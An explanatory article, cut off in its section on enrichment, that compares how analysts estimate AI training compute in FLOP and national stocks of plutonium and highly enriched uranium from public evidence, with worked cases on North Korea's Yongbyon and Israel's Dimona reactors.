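# Estimating AI training compute and nuclear material stockpiles from public evidence

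## What is being estimated, and by whom

Most governments that hold plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials at the core of nuclear weapons, say little about how much they have, and most companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models say little about how much computation the training took. Outside analysts have estimated both from public evidence, including satellite pictures, technical papers, sales records, leaks, and whatever the owners choose to release. The nuclear estimates go back to the Cold War and the AI ones only to about 2018, but both use much the same arithmetic.

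### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, a cluster of specialised chips computes the model's prediction of the next word in a text, compares it with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. It does this over trillions of words. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is scored on them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this second stage. A training run is one instance of the training process for one model.

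Training a model comes down to additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed and is the figure given on its data sheet. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) in a common number format. No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because they sit idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs.

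California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for the largest AI models at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). One H100 running at its peak would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations, while 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about a month. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

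### Plutonium and highly enriched uranium

Both materials start from natural uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a lighter isotope (the same element with fewer neutrons) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. In a modern plant, uranium gas enters fast-spinning centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant passes it through many in sequence.

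The separative work unit (SWU) measures enrichment effort, and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. Enrichment leaves behind tails, depleted uranium that still contains some uranium-235. An operator who is short of natural uranium can extract more of the uranium-235, but each kilogram of product then requires more SWU. Outsiders seldom know how much uranium-235 the operator left in the tails.

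Uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 counts as highly enriched (HEU), and weapon-grade uranium has about 90 percent or more. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 percent. The same kind of enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. The 20 percent line is partly a convention. Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that uranium above 10 percent could in theory make a practical weapon, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, still uses the 20 percent threshold.

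Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 within days. The neutrons come from the same splitting atoms that heat the reactor, so the reactor's thermal power, in megawatts of heat (MWt), largely determines how fast plutonium builds up. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. The extracted material, called separated plutonium, can be used in weapons or in new fuel. World totals normally leave out the plutonium that remains in spent fuel.

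Weapon-grade plutonium usually contains more than 90 percent plutonium-239. Plutonium from typical spent power-reactor fuel contains only 50 to 60 percent, and weapon designers like it less because it emits more heat and radiation. Friess and colleagues point out that it still works, even in a first-generation design. This is why estimates include the civil stocks of countries like Japan alongside military ones.

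To relate kilograms to bombs, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state needs for its first bomb. It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. The agency also reports in this unit, so outsiders may have to convert its figures back to kilograms. For the end of 2023, it listed 156 significant quantities of HEU under its safeguards (inspections and accounting) in states without nuclear weapons. Friess and colleagues convert that to at least 3.9 tonnes. The figure is a minimum because the unit counts only the uranium-235 in HEU, not the other uranium.

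### The shared calculation

Estimates for all three quantities can take the same form:

$$\text{amount} = \text{capacity} \times \text{time} \times \text{efficiency} - \text{other uses and losses}$$

| | Plutonium | HEU | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Thermal power of the reactor (MWt) | SWU per year of the plant | Number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each |
| Time | Days of operation | Years of operation | Length of the training run |
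| Efficiency | Grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat | Kilograms of HEU per SWU, which depends on the tails | Utilization |
| Other uses and losses | Production of other materials, losses in reprocessing, weapon tests | Enrichment for power reactors, weapon tests, naval fuel | Chips busy with experiments, other models or paying users |

A reactor built for plutonium yields a little under a gram per megawatt-day, and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes around 200 SWU.

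The research institute Epoch AI used the same terms to study why training compute has grown. It fitted a trend to each term across 63 leading models released from 2018 on. The number of chips in a run rose about 1.7-fold a year, the speed of each chip about 1.4-fold, and the length of the run about 1.5-fold. Utilization also seemed to rise, perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models, did not trust them much, and left utilization out of its main analysis.

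The subtraction can change an estimate substantially. Israel's reactor at Dimona can make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear weapons, but neutrons used to make tritium can't also make plutonium. Friess and colleagues put Israel's stock at about 860 kg of plutonium, assuming that Dimona has spent part of its time making tritium since 1997. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as 1,130 kg. Both estimates use the same reactor power and running time, so the difference of more than 30 significant quantities comes from a guess about what the reactor was making.

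AI companies' data centers present the same ambiguity. Transformer reports an Epoch estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of one year, and another estimate that 44 percent of its computing went into answering users. Multiplying the computing power of all the chips by the time elapsed would therefore badly overstate the compute that went into a model. When the evidence concerns the cluster that trained the model, there may be little other use to subtract.

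A nuclear stockpile accumulates over decades, while training compute is counted for a single model. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nearly everything a country separated in the 1950s still exists unless somebody exploded it, burned it as fuel or lost it. The United Kingdom stopped making HEU for weapons in 1962 and the United States stopped making military plutonium in 1988, so estimating such stocks from production requires reconstructing how facilities that shut down long ago operated. A training run is over in months, and the next model starts from zero or from whatever part of an older model the developer reuses.

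Inspectors with access could, in principle, check an estimate of a country's plutonium by weighing the material. The operations in a training run leave no material behind, so an estimate of compute could be checked only against the developer's records and the model itself.

### The estimators

Serious public accounting of weapon material developed in the 1980s, when both superpowers kept their production figures secret. The physicist Frank von Hippel, at Princeton University, worked with David Albright and Barbara Levi on *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (1986). The group had in mind a verified halt to the production of plutonium and HEU for weapons, which nobody could judge without some idea of how much each side already had.

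The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, came to the subject through its work on nuclear arsenals. In 1984 Thomas Cochran, William Arkin and colleagues began its *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a series of reference volumes that covered warheads and, later, the plants that made the materials for them. They wanted people without a security clearance to be able to take part in the debate.

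The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the first full survey of the world's civil and military stocks in 1993. The second edition, *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996* (Albright, Berkhout and Walker, 1997), is still useful because it explains its methods at length and has separate chapters on difficult countries such as North Korea and Iraq. Albright, Berkhout and Walker expected the new edition to take a few months, but so much information had come out after the Cold War that they rewrote nearly every part of it. In the preface, SIPRI's director, Adam Daniel Rotfeld, gave the purpose as control of these materials, and wrote that control "must begin with understanding and with transparency".

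These groups were not independent. Albright and colleagues drew on work at Princeton, the University of Sussex and the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington group that Albright founded. They also thanked von Hippel and NRDC's Cochran for help. Agreement between two groups' estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The institute has since concentrated on individual countries of concern, especially Iran and North Korea, often working from satellite images.

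The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), based at Princeton, is the main source of estimates of world stocks today. Von Hippel helped found it in 2006. Its members come from states with and without nuclear weapons, and it works toward securing and reducing the stocks. Friess, Kütt and their co-authors belong to the panel, and SIPRI publishes the panel's estimates in its yearbook.

*AI and Compute* (2018), a short OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, is the forerunner of today's AI compute estimates. They estimated the training compute of a couple of dozen well-known models and found that the amount used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose compute outsiders try to estimate.

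Epoch AI took over this work and made it systematic. According to its *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021 and founded the organisation after their 2022 paper on compute trends did well. Its database now covers more than 3,700 models dating back to 1950. For many of them, the developer never reported the compute, so Epoch estimates it from what the developer did report.

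Epoch estimates training compute more for forecasting than for control. Analysts want the figures to help separate two explanations of AI progress, which Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, calls compute and "know-how". If progress comes mostly from more compute, limits on chip production and electricity will eventually slow it, but those limits will matter much less if it comes mostly from better methods. Laws with thresholds in FLOP have since given the figures a second use, closer to the nuclear analysts' original purpose.

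### Current totals

The world held about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material at the beginning of 2025, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, published in June 2026. About 1,240 tonnes of this was unirradiated HEU (highly enriched uranium that has not been through a reactor), and about 570 tonnes was separated plutonium.

The two stocks have different owners and uses. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, compared with only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium, which is still 17,500 significant quantities. Russia holds about 88 tonnes of that plutonium, the United States 38.4, France about 6, and the United Kingdom and China around 3 each. The other 430 tonnes of plutonium is mostly civil material from power-reactor fuel, along with military material that its owners have declared surplus or promised not to use in weapons. The United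 Kingdom has declared 116.8 tonnes of civil plutonium and France 99.5, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4. IPFM gives Russia's share of the 430 tonnes as 116.1, but its listed components add up to 106.1, which fits the world total better.

HEU stockpiles are even more concentrated. Friess and colleagues put Russia's stockpile at 680 tonnes and the United States' at 481 tonnes at the start of 2024. The American figure is based on government declarations and has no error margin. The Russian figure is an estimate, and the margin on its military part is plus or minus 120 tonnes, which is more than the HEU held by all other countries combined.

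These totals change little from year to year. Between the start of 2024 and the start of 2025, the rounded figure for HEU stayed the same and the one for plutonium rose from 565 to 570 tonnes.

Training compute has no comparable world stock, so analysts quote the largest known run and the rate of growth. An undated Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That record may well be out of date, because the same summary lists the largest known data center as equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists one of 1.5 million. There may also be larger runs with no public estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and that almost none of the leading models of the past year has one.

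Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, it has grown by a factor of about 10,000. The 90 percent confidence interval for the annual rate is 4-fold to 6-fold, but it reflects only the models whose compute Epoch could estimate. Few of the newest models are among them, so the rate is a better guide to growth up to 2025 than to growth in 2026.

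There is some reason to be careful about extending it. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had already passed that mark in February 2025. McCandlish said "most", though, so the largest Claude models could be exceptions.

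## Plutonium estimated from reactor power

Because a reactor makes heat and plutonium together, an analyst who knows how much heat it has produced can calculate roughly how much plutonium it has made. Albright (2015), in *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory*, writes the calculation like this:

$$\text{plutonium (kg)} = P \times C \times D \times F \times 0.001$$

P is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts. C is its capacity factor, the share of full output the reactor delivers over the period, and D is the number of days in that period. F is the number of grams of plutonium produced per megawatt-day, the heat that one megawatt delivers in a day. The last term converts grams to kilograms.

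Reactor power gives an estimate of the plutonium in the fuel when it leaves the reactor. To estimate the stockpile, the analyst subtracts the plutonium that stayed in the fuel, was lost in reprocessing, was used in nuclear tests or decayed.

### Grams per megawatt-day

Von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986), in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, derived F for American production reactors. For each gram of weapon-grade plutonium that such a reactor makes, about 1.09 grams of uranium-235 split, and so do 0.12 grams of plutonium that formed earlier. A gram of either releases slightly less than one megawatt-day of heat:

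$$1.09 \times 0.96 + 0.12 \times 0.98 \approx 1.16 \text{ megawatt-days per gram}$$

One megawatt-day therefore goes with 1/1.16, or 0.86, grams of plutonium. The group allowed an error of 0.04 either way.

The supply of neutrons keeps F from going much higher. An average fission in these reactors releases 2.49 neutrons, and 2.31 remain after uranium-235 absorbs some without splitting. One of those has to split another atom to keep the chain reaction going, and about 0.89 go into making plutonium. The other 0.42 escape the core or are absorbed by the coolant, the structure, or any other material the operator has put in the core.

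Later figures let researchers check F against real output. The US government had released the heat output of its production reactors by the 1980s, and in 1996 it declared how much plutonium they had made. Von Hippel (2011) divided the plutonium by the heat output in *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*. The eight original reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had made about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day by 1963, close to the 0.87 that Alexander Glaser of Princeton had calculated from the physics. The reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, had made only about 0.57 by 1984.

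Tritium production accounts for most of the missing 0.3 grams. The Savannah River operators put lithium in the reactors, and lithium-6 produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The same neutron could instead have made an atom of plutonium-239, which weighs 80 times as much as a tritium atom. The official American conversion rate was 72 grams of weapon-grade plutonium per gram of tritium, a little under 80 because some plutonium atoms absorb a second neutron. Von Hippel checked that the implied amount of tritium was plausible. It came to about 7.5 kg a year between 1970 and 1984, enough to offset decay in a stock of some 130 kg, or about 6 grams for each of the 23,000 American warheads of the time.

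F also falls if the fuel stays in the reactor longer, because more of the plutonium splits or absorbs further neutrons. For the lower-grade plutonium that Hanford made in its later years, von Hippel uses an F of 0.7. An outsider can usually calculate this effect fairly well from the reactor's design and the grade of plutonium, but lithium in the core is much harder to detect.

### From production to stockpile

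Von Hippel and colleagues' 1986 estimate of the American stockpile started from the heat produced at both sites, about 57 million megawatt-days each. At 0.86 grams per megawatt-day, that made 99 tonnes of plutonium, plus or minus 5. They subtracted 4 tonnes for tritium production, 3 for weapon tests, 2 for processing losses, 1 for other isotopes and 1 for miscellaneous uses. They added 2 tonnes for imports from Britain and for lower-grade plutonium that the government had blended up to weapon grade. This left 90 tonnes, plus or minus 7.

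The tritium correction was the most uncertain of these (the group wrote it as 4 plus or minus 4), and it was too small. Savannah River's heat output corresponded to 49 tonnes of plutonium before corrections, but the United States later declared 36. The reactors' other products had displaced about 13 tonnes of plutonium, but the group had subtracted only 5.

Plutonium left in spent fuel can also matter. At Hanford, about 4 tonnes stayed in fuel that nobody reprocessed. Radioactive decay has little effect, since only about 0.14 percent of plutonium-239 decays in 50 years.

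### Yongbyon

A 25 MWt reactor that runs 80 percent of the year produces 25 × 365 × 0.8 = 7,300 megawatt-days of heat. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it makes about 6.6 kg of plutonium a year, somewhat less than one significant quantity.

These are roughly the figures for the older reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, about 100 km north of the capital. The reactor started up in 1986 and has been the country's main source of plutonium. It is based on a British design from the 1950s and uses graphite to slow the neutrons, gas for cooling, and about 50 tonnes of natural uranium as fuel. It is often called the 5 MWe reactor, after its electrical output, which is much smaller than its heat output.

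Published estimates of its yearly production are slightly lower than 6.6 kg. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) gives 6 kg, and Park and Glaser's *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production in North Korea's Experimental Light Water Reactor* (2024) gives "up to 6 kg". A lower power would explain the difference. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Yongbyon Reactor and Fuel Cycle* (2014), the reactor's nominal maximum is 25 MWt, but it runs at less. At 20 MWt, the same calculation gives 5.3 kg.

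An older estimate is hard to reconcile with either power. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* put production at about 40 kg over four years, with the reactor running about 80 percent of the time. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, that would require about 38 MWt, roughly 50 percent more than the nominal power.

North Korean officials told visitors in 2005 that the reactor had run well at its full 25 MWt from February 2003 to the end of March 2005, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Technical Assessment of NK Nuclear Program* (2005). The reactor would have made about 18 kg of plutonium in that time if it never stopped, or about 14 kg at 80 percent of that output. North Korea wanted other countries to believe in its deterrent, so it had a motive to exaggerate, and no inspectors were on site to check. *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*, which Hecker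 wrote after a visit in late 2006, estimated that the country had separated 40 to 50 kg in total before its first nuclear test that October.

The biggest dispute about Yongbyon was over a shutdown of about 70 days in 1989, which was long enough for the operators to replace some or all of the reactor's fuel. When IAEA inspectors first came in 1992, North Korea told them that it had removed only a few hundred damaged fuel rods and had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from them in a single campaign. The inspectors' samples pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

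*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) calculates that a full core would have held 8.8 kg of plutonium by the time of the shutdown. The simple formula gives 9 kg, based on 50 tonnes of uranium that had each produced about 200 megawatt-days of heat, or 10,000 megawatt-days in total. The IAEA's data allowed for as much as 14 kg.

Measurements of the reactor in 1992 couldn't show whether it still held its original core, because an original core run at low power since 1986 and a replacement core run at high power since 1989 would have reached the same state by then. Radiation readings from individual fuel rods could have distinguished the two cases if inspectors had known where in the core each rod had been. In 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor quickly and mixed up the rods, apparently on purpose. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty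 about how much plutonium North Korea made depends on whether the power record is complete and, to a lesser degree, on how accurate it is.

They propose using an antineutrino detector to keep such a record without relying on the operator. Fission produces antineutrinos, particles that no practical shield can stop. If North Korea allowed its installation, a five-tonne detector 20 metres from the core could measure the reactor's power to within about 2 percent.

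### Steam and warm water

North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and restarted the reactor the next month, as Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016) recount in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*. Since then, except for a period of renewed access during the Six-Party Talks, outsiders have had to judge from satellite images when the reactor was running. They look for warm water flowing from the cooling system, steam above the turbine building, and heat from the buildings.

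One such image, from 5 December 2025, shows hot water leaving the cooling system in a snowy landscape and steam rising from the turbine building. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) takes this as evidence that the reactor was running. It also quotes the IAEA, which believes that the reactor stopped for refueling in August 2024 and restarted in mid-October. The image was taken about 416 days after the restart. If the reactor ran throughout that period, it made about 7.5 kg of plutonium at 20 MWt, or 9.4 kg at 25 MWt. This plutonium was still in the fuel, so it did not yet count toward an estimate of separated plutonium.

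The satellite evidence helps much more with estimating the running time, D, than the power, P. Steam shows that a reactor is on, but it's a poor guide to whether the power is 15 or 25 MWt. The estimate of D is also uncertain, because each image captures one moment and the analyst has to guess what happened between images.

Images of shutdowns can also help estimate plutonium production. A newer and larger reactor at Yongbyon, the Experimental Light Water Reactor, has a nominal power of 100 MWt, and hot water in satellite images showed that it was operating in October 2023. To make weapon-grade plutonium in it, North Korea would have to change the fuel often, and each change takes time. Open Nuclear Network's *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* puts the theoretical maximum at 20 kg a year but reduces it to 15 because the observed shutdowns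 lasted several weeks. Park and Glaser also estimate about 15 kg from a simulation of the core. Both figures describe what the reactor could produce, but North Korea may be running it for electricity or tritium. To separate the plutonium, it would also have to reprocess ceramic fuel, which is harder than reprocessing the metal fuel it is used to.

### A Monte Carlo model of North Korea

*Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Material Inventory* uses ranges for its many uncertain inputs, because a single best guess for each can make the result look more exact than it is. It is a joint project of the Royal United Services Institute and two non-proliferation research groups, VERTIC in London and the James Martin Center in California. The team modelled the country's whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to separated plutonium and enriched uranium, in ORION, a simulator from the UK National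 Nuclear Laboratory.

A scenario in the model has up to 70 parameters, such as the reactor's thermal power and the dates on which each period of operation began and ended. For each parameter, the team set a range from public evidence and decided how likely each value in it was. They treated every possible start or end date in its range as equally likely. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks a random value for every parameter, calculates the resulting stockpile, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty in the parameters affects the stockpile estimate.

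If the start dates of several operating periods are each wrong by a few weeks, the errors partly cancel out, but assuming a power 10 percent too high makes the plutonium estimate for every period 10 percent too high. The team can run a sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that affect the stockpile estimate most, and future inspectors could then check those first.

The model estimates the stockpile through the end of 2023. Its results for enriched uranium vary widely between scenarios, but those for plutonium are similar in all of them, partly because the team made the same choices about plutonium each time. It counted only the older Yongbyon reactor and assumed that North Korea always had enough uranium to fuel it. It left out a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which probably made less than 1 kg of plutonium, though Christensen and colleagues cite a theoretical upper limit of 4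 kg. The spread of the results reflects only the uncertainties the team included in its ranges, so it does not account for a source of plutonium that nobody suspected.

The model is also not an independent check on earlier estimates. The team says it used data from the IAEA, governments and other research groups, and studied the assumptions of Stanford University and the Institute for Science and International Security in particular.

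### Dimona and Vanunu's figures

Competing power estimates for Yongbyon mostly fall within a few megawatts of each other, while those for Israel's Dimona reactor range from 26 to 150 MWt. Israel admits that the reactor exists but discloses nothing about how it runs.

France helped to build Israel's Dimona reactor, which began operating in December 1963. It uses heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons, so F is slightly higher than at Hanford; Albright uses 0.95 to 0.97 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. The original specification was 24 to 26 MWt. The IAEA's database still listed 26 in 2021, and Bloomberg's *Reactor Sustaining Israeli Weapons Needs Overhaul, Expert Says* gives the same figure. But in 1961 the site's director told two American visitors that the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 MWt each, enough for about 40 MWt. At that power, running for the equivalent of 270 full days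 a year, it would make about 10 kg of plutonium annually. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Israel's Nuclear Inventory* (2025) cites a 1980 study for the US Congress that gave 9 to 10 kg.

Mordechai Vanunu's account pointed to much more. Vanunu was a technician at Dimona from 1976 to 1985 and worked part of that time in the underground plant that separates the plutonium. He secretly took about sixty photographs and left Israel with them and his notes. The *Sunday Times* of London published the story on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him, and an Israeli court later tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

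Experts broadly accept that Vanunu's information was genuine. But his most useful figures were about the separation plant, so analysts have to run the formula backwards, from plutonium to power, and his figures support more than one answer. According to the transcripts of his interviews, one unit of the plant handled a solution with about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre, at a standard flow of 20.9 litres an hour. The plant ran day and night for 242 days a year:

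$$0.175 \times 20.9 \times 24 \times 242 \approx 21{,}200 \text{ grams, or about 21 kg a year}$$

However, Vanunu said that the actual flow was 150 to 175 percent of the standard, and at 35 litres an hour the result is about 36 kg. He also described the plant's final product, nine metal "buttons" a week of 130 grams each. That comes to about 40 kg a year, the figure the *Sunday Times* printed.

Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, worked out the power that 36 kg a year would require:

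$$\frac{36{,}000}{0.96 \times 270} \approx 139 \text{ MWt}$$

This is close to the 150 MWt that Frank Barnaby, a British scientist who interviewed Vanunu, attributed to him.

There are good reasons to doubt such a high figure. A reactor designed for about 40 MWt would need far more cooling to run at 140 MWt, yet satellite images from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers, though Israel could have replaced the equipment inside them. The reactor would also need a much larger core, or new fuel more often than every three months, the interval that Vanunu gave. Some analysts suggest that Vanunu saw the plant working through a backlog of spent fuel, but Glaser and Miller reply that a backlog can't fully explain such high output over eight years.

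Albright rejects 150 MWt and assumes that the power never exceeded 70 MWt. An American official had told him that this was the consensus among government specialists, and a former head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had told him that plutonium was harder to produce than many people think. Both sources are unnamed and the second remark is vague, but both were in a position to know.

### The 2021 reconstruction

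Ten years after his paper with Miller, Glaser returned to the problem with de Troullioud de Lanversin in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (2021). They start from the standard flow, rounded down to 20 kg of plutonium a year, and ask what kind of reactor would fit the rest of Vanunu's account.

The solution in the plant contained 450 grams of uranium and 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre, or 0.39 grams of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium. To make 20 kg of plutonium a year, Israel had to process about 51 tonnes of uranium. The reactor used three loads of fuel a year, so its core held about 17 tonnes.

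The American visitors' report from 1961 describes a core that would hold only half as much uranium. But it gives the fuel rods' thickness as 3.56 cm, while Vanunu said they were two inches (about 5 cm) thick. Rods of 5 cm hold twice as much uranium in the same space. Vanunu's figures for the plant therefore fit his description of the rods, though he was probably not thinking of the connection when he gave them.

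Simulations of the core then gave F and the power. They showed that the thicker rods needed slightly enriched uranium, and that the lithium used to make tritium required more enrichment.

| Period | Power | Uranium-235 in the fuel | Grams of plutonium per megawatt-day | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1970 | 39 MWt | 0.71% (natural) | 0.98 | 10 kg |
| 1971–1976 | 71 MWt | 0.95% | 1.04 | 20 kg |
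| 1977–1986 | 86 MWt | 1.5%, with lithium | 0.86 | 20 kg |

Between the second period and the third, reactor power rises by a fifth but plutonium production stays the same, because the extra neutrons go into making tritium.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think the button count may have included old plutonium that Israel was recasting for new weapon designs. This wouldn't explain the faster flow of solution that Vanunu reported, since the solution came from dissolved fuel. They reject the higher output mainly because it would require an impractical amount of fuel and reactor power. They did not model the reactor's cooling and assume that Israel could upgrade it to handle 86 MWt.

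### Power, purpose and the size of Israel's stockpile

There is no witness like Vanunu for the years since 1986, when Dimona may have made most of its plutonium. Estimates for the whole period depend on what the analyst assumes about power and purpose:

| Assumption | Total plutonium | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 40 MWt | about 465–500 kg | 2010 | Glaser and Miller |
| 40–70 MWt, running 60–80% of the time | 660 ± 115 kg | end of 2014 | Albright |
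| Several power histories, some reaching 140 MWt | 800 ± 125 kg | 2010 | Glaser and Miller |
| 86 MWt from 1977, plutonium output halved from 1987 | 730 kg | end of 2020 | Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin |
| The same, halved from 1997 | 830 kg | end of 2020 | Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin |
| The same, never reduced | 1,070 kg | end of 2020 | Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin |

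Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate 830 kg of plutonium, plus or minus 100 kg. They say they can't tell which scenario is most likely or give definitive error bars, and they call the halving arbitrary. If Israel simply left the fuel in the reactor longer to save uranium, output would fall by only 20 to 25 percent. Another three years at the same rates would bring the total to 860 kg with the reduction from 1997 and 1,130 kg without it. Friess and colleagues give the same two figures for Israel's stock.

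Albright's error range has a different meaning. His 115 kg on either side covers about 80 percent of the results of a Monte Carlo simulation, which ran from 400 to 915 kg. The inputs were power, capacity factor, F, processing losses of 2 to 4 percent, and a 50 percent chance that Israel used 3 to 5 kg in a suspected nuclear test in 1979. The simulation capped power at 70 MWt, so the range doesn't account for the possibility that he is wrong about the maximum power.

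Two estimates can also agree despite different assumptions. The 2021 scenario with a reduction from 1987 gives a total of 670 kg if it stops at the end of 2014, almost the same as Albright's 660 kg. Albright assumes a less powerful reactor that spends more time shut down, while the 2021 scenario assumes a more powerful one that makes less plutonium after 1986. The agreement lends some support to a total of about this size, but is little evidence of how the reactor ran.

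The case for a change of purpose rests on Israel's need for tritium. If Israel has 100 warheads with 10 grams of tritium each, it has to make 55 grams a year to replace the roughly 5.5 percent that decays, and the simulated reactor makes 56. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, described Dimona to Bloomberg as the source of Israel's tritium. Israel therefore has a reason to keep the reactor running even if it wants no more plutonium. It may already have enough, since 830 kg would make about 166 warheads at 5 kg each, twice the 80 to 85 that independent analysts think it has. Steam from the cooling towers in February 2021 showed that Dimona was still operating, but the steam would look the same whichever material the reactor was making.

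### Krypton-85

Analysts can also look for signs of plutonium at the reprocessing plant, such as krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms when atoms split. Most of the gas stays inside the fuel until the plant dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium, and then it usually escapes into the air. It spreads around the world and has a half-life of 10.7 years.

Von Hippel and colleagues used krypton-85 gas in 1986 to estimate Soviet plutonium production, because they had no figures for the power of Soviet reactors. They used air samples from many latitudes to estimate how much of the gas the world had released by the end of 1983. They then subtracted the releases from reprocessing plants and leaking fuel outside the communist countries and from nuclear explosions everywhere. This left about 60 million curies (a unit of radioactivity), plus or minus 10 million, for the Soviet Union. Fuel from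 a reactor like those at Hanford releases about 0.43 curies per gram of weapon-grade plutonium, so the Soviet Union could have separated up to 140 tonnes, plus or minus 25.

They treated this as an upper bound, because Soviet plants also reprocessed fuel from submarines, research reactors and power stations. As a test, they applied the same method to the United States and got 110 tonnes, compared with 90 from their more detailed estimate. The gas also gave them a rough idea of timing. From mid-1972 to the end of 1983, Soviet releases of the gas matched 7.4 ± 2.8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the peak American rate of the early 1960s. This suggested that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had not cut back.

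Krypton-85 can be used to check a reactor's assumed power, but not what the reactor was making. Like heat, it measures how many atoms have split, regardless of what the spare neutrons made. American data show the same problem with two other fission products. Before the heat figures were released, von Hippel and colleagues used the strontium-90 and cesium-137 in Savannah River's waste tanks to estimate that the site had made 48 to 51 tonnes of plutonium. The heat figures gave 49 tonnes, but the United States later declared only 36 tonnes.

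The method also depends on a small difference between large numbers. The group assumed that 0.2 percent of the krypton in Western power-reactor fuel leaked out before reprocessing, and noted that a leak rate of 1 percent or more would significantly change the results for recent years. The global method cannot detect a small producer. At 20 kg of plutonium a year, Dimona would release about 9,000 curies of krypton, less than a thousandth of the uncertainty in the Soviet figure.

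A detector close to a plant may still be able to detect whether any reprocessing is going on. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that this could verify an Israeli promise to stop separating plutonium. Israel could keep Dimona running for tritium, and monitors would only have to confirm that no krypton-85 was coming from the site.

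## Highly enriched uranium estimated from enrichment capacity

A centrifuge plant releases no krypton-85 and gives off little heat, so it lacks most of the signs that analysts use to study reactors. They have to estimate its output from the number of centrifuges inside and how much enriching each can do, measured in separative work units.

### Separative work

An enrichment plant divides its feed, usually natural uranium, into product and tails. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in one or the other, so the three enrichment levels determine how much feed the plant needs:

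$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}$$

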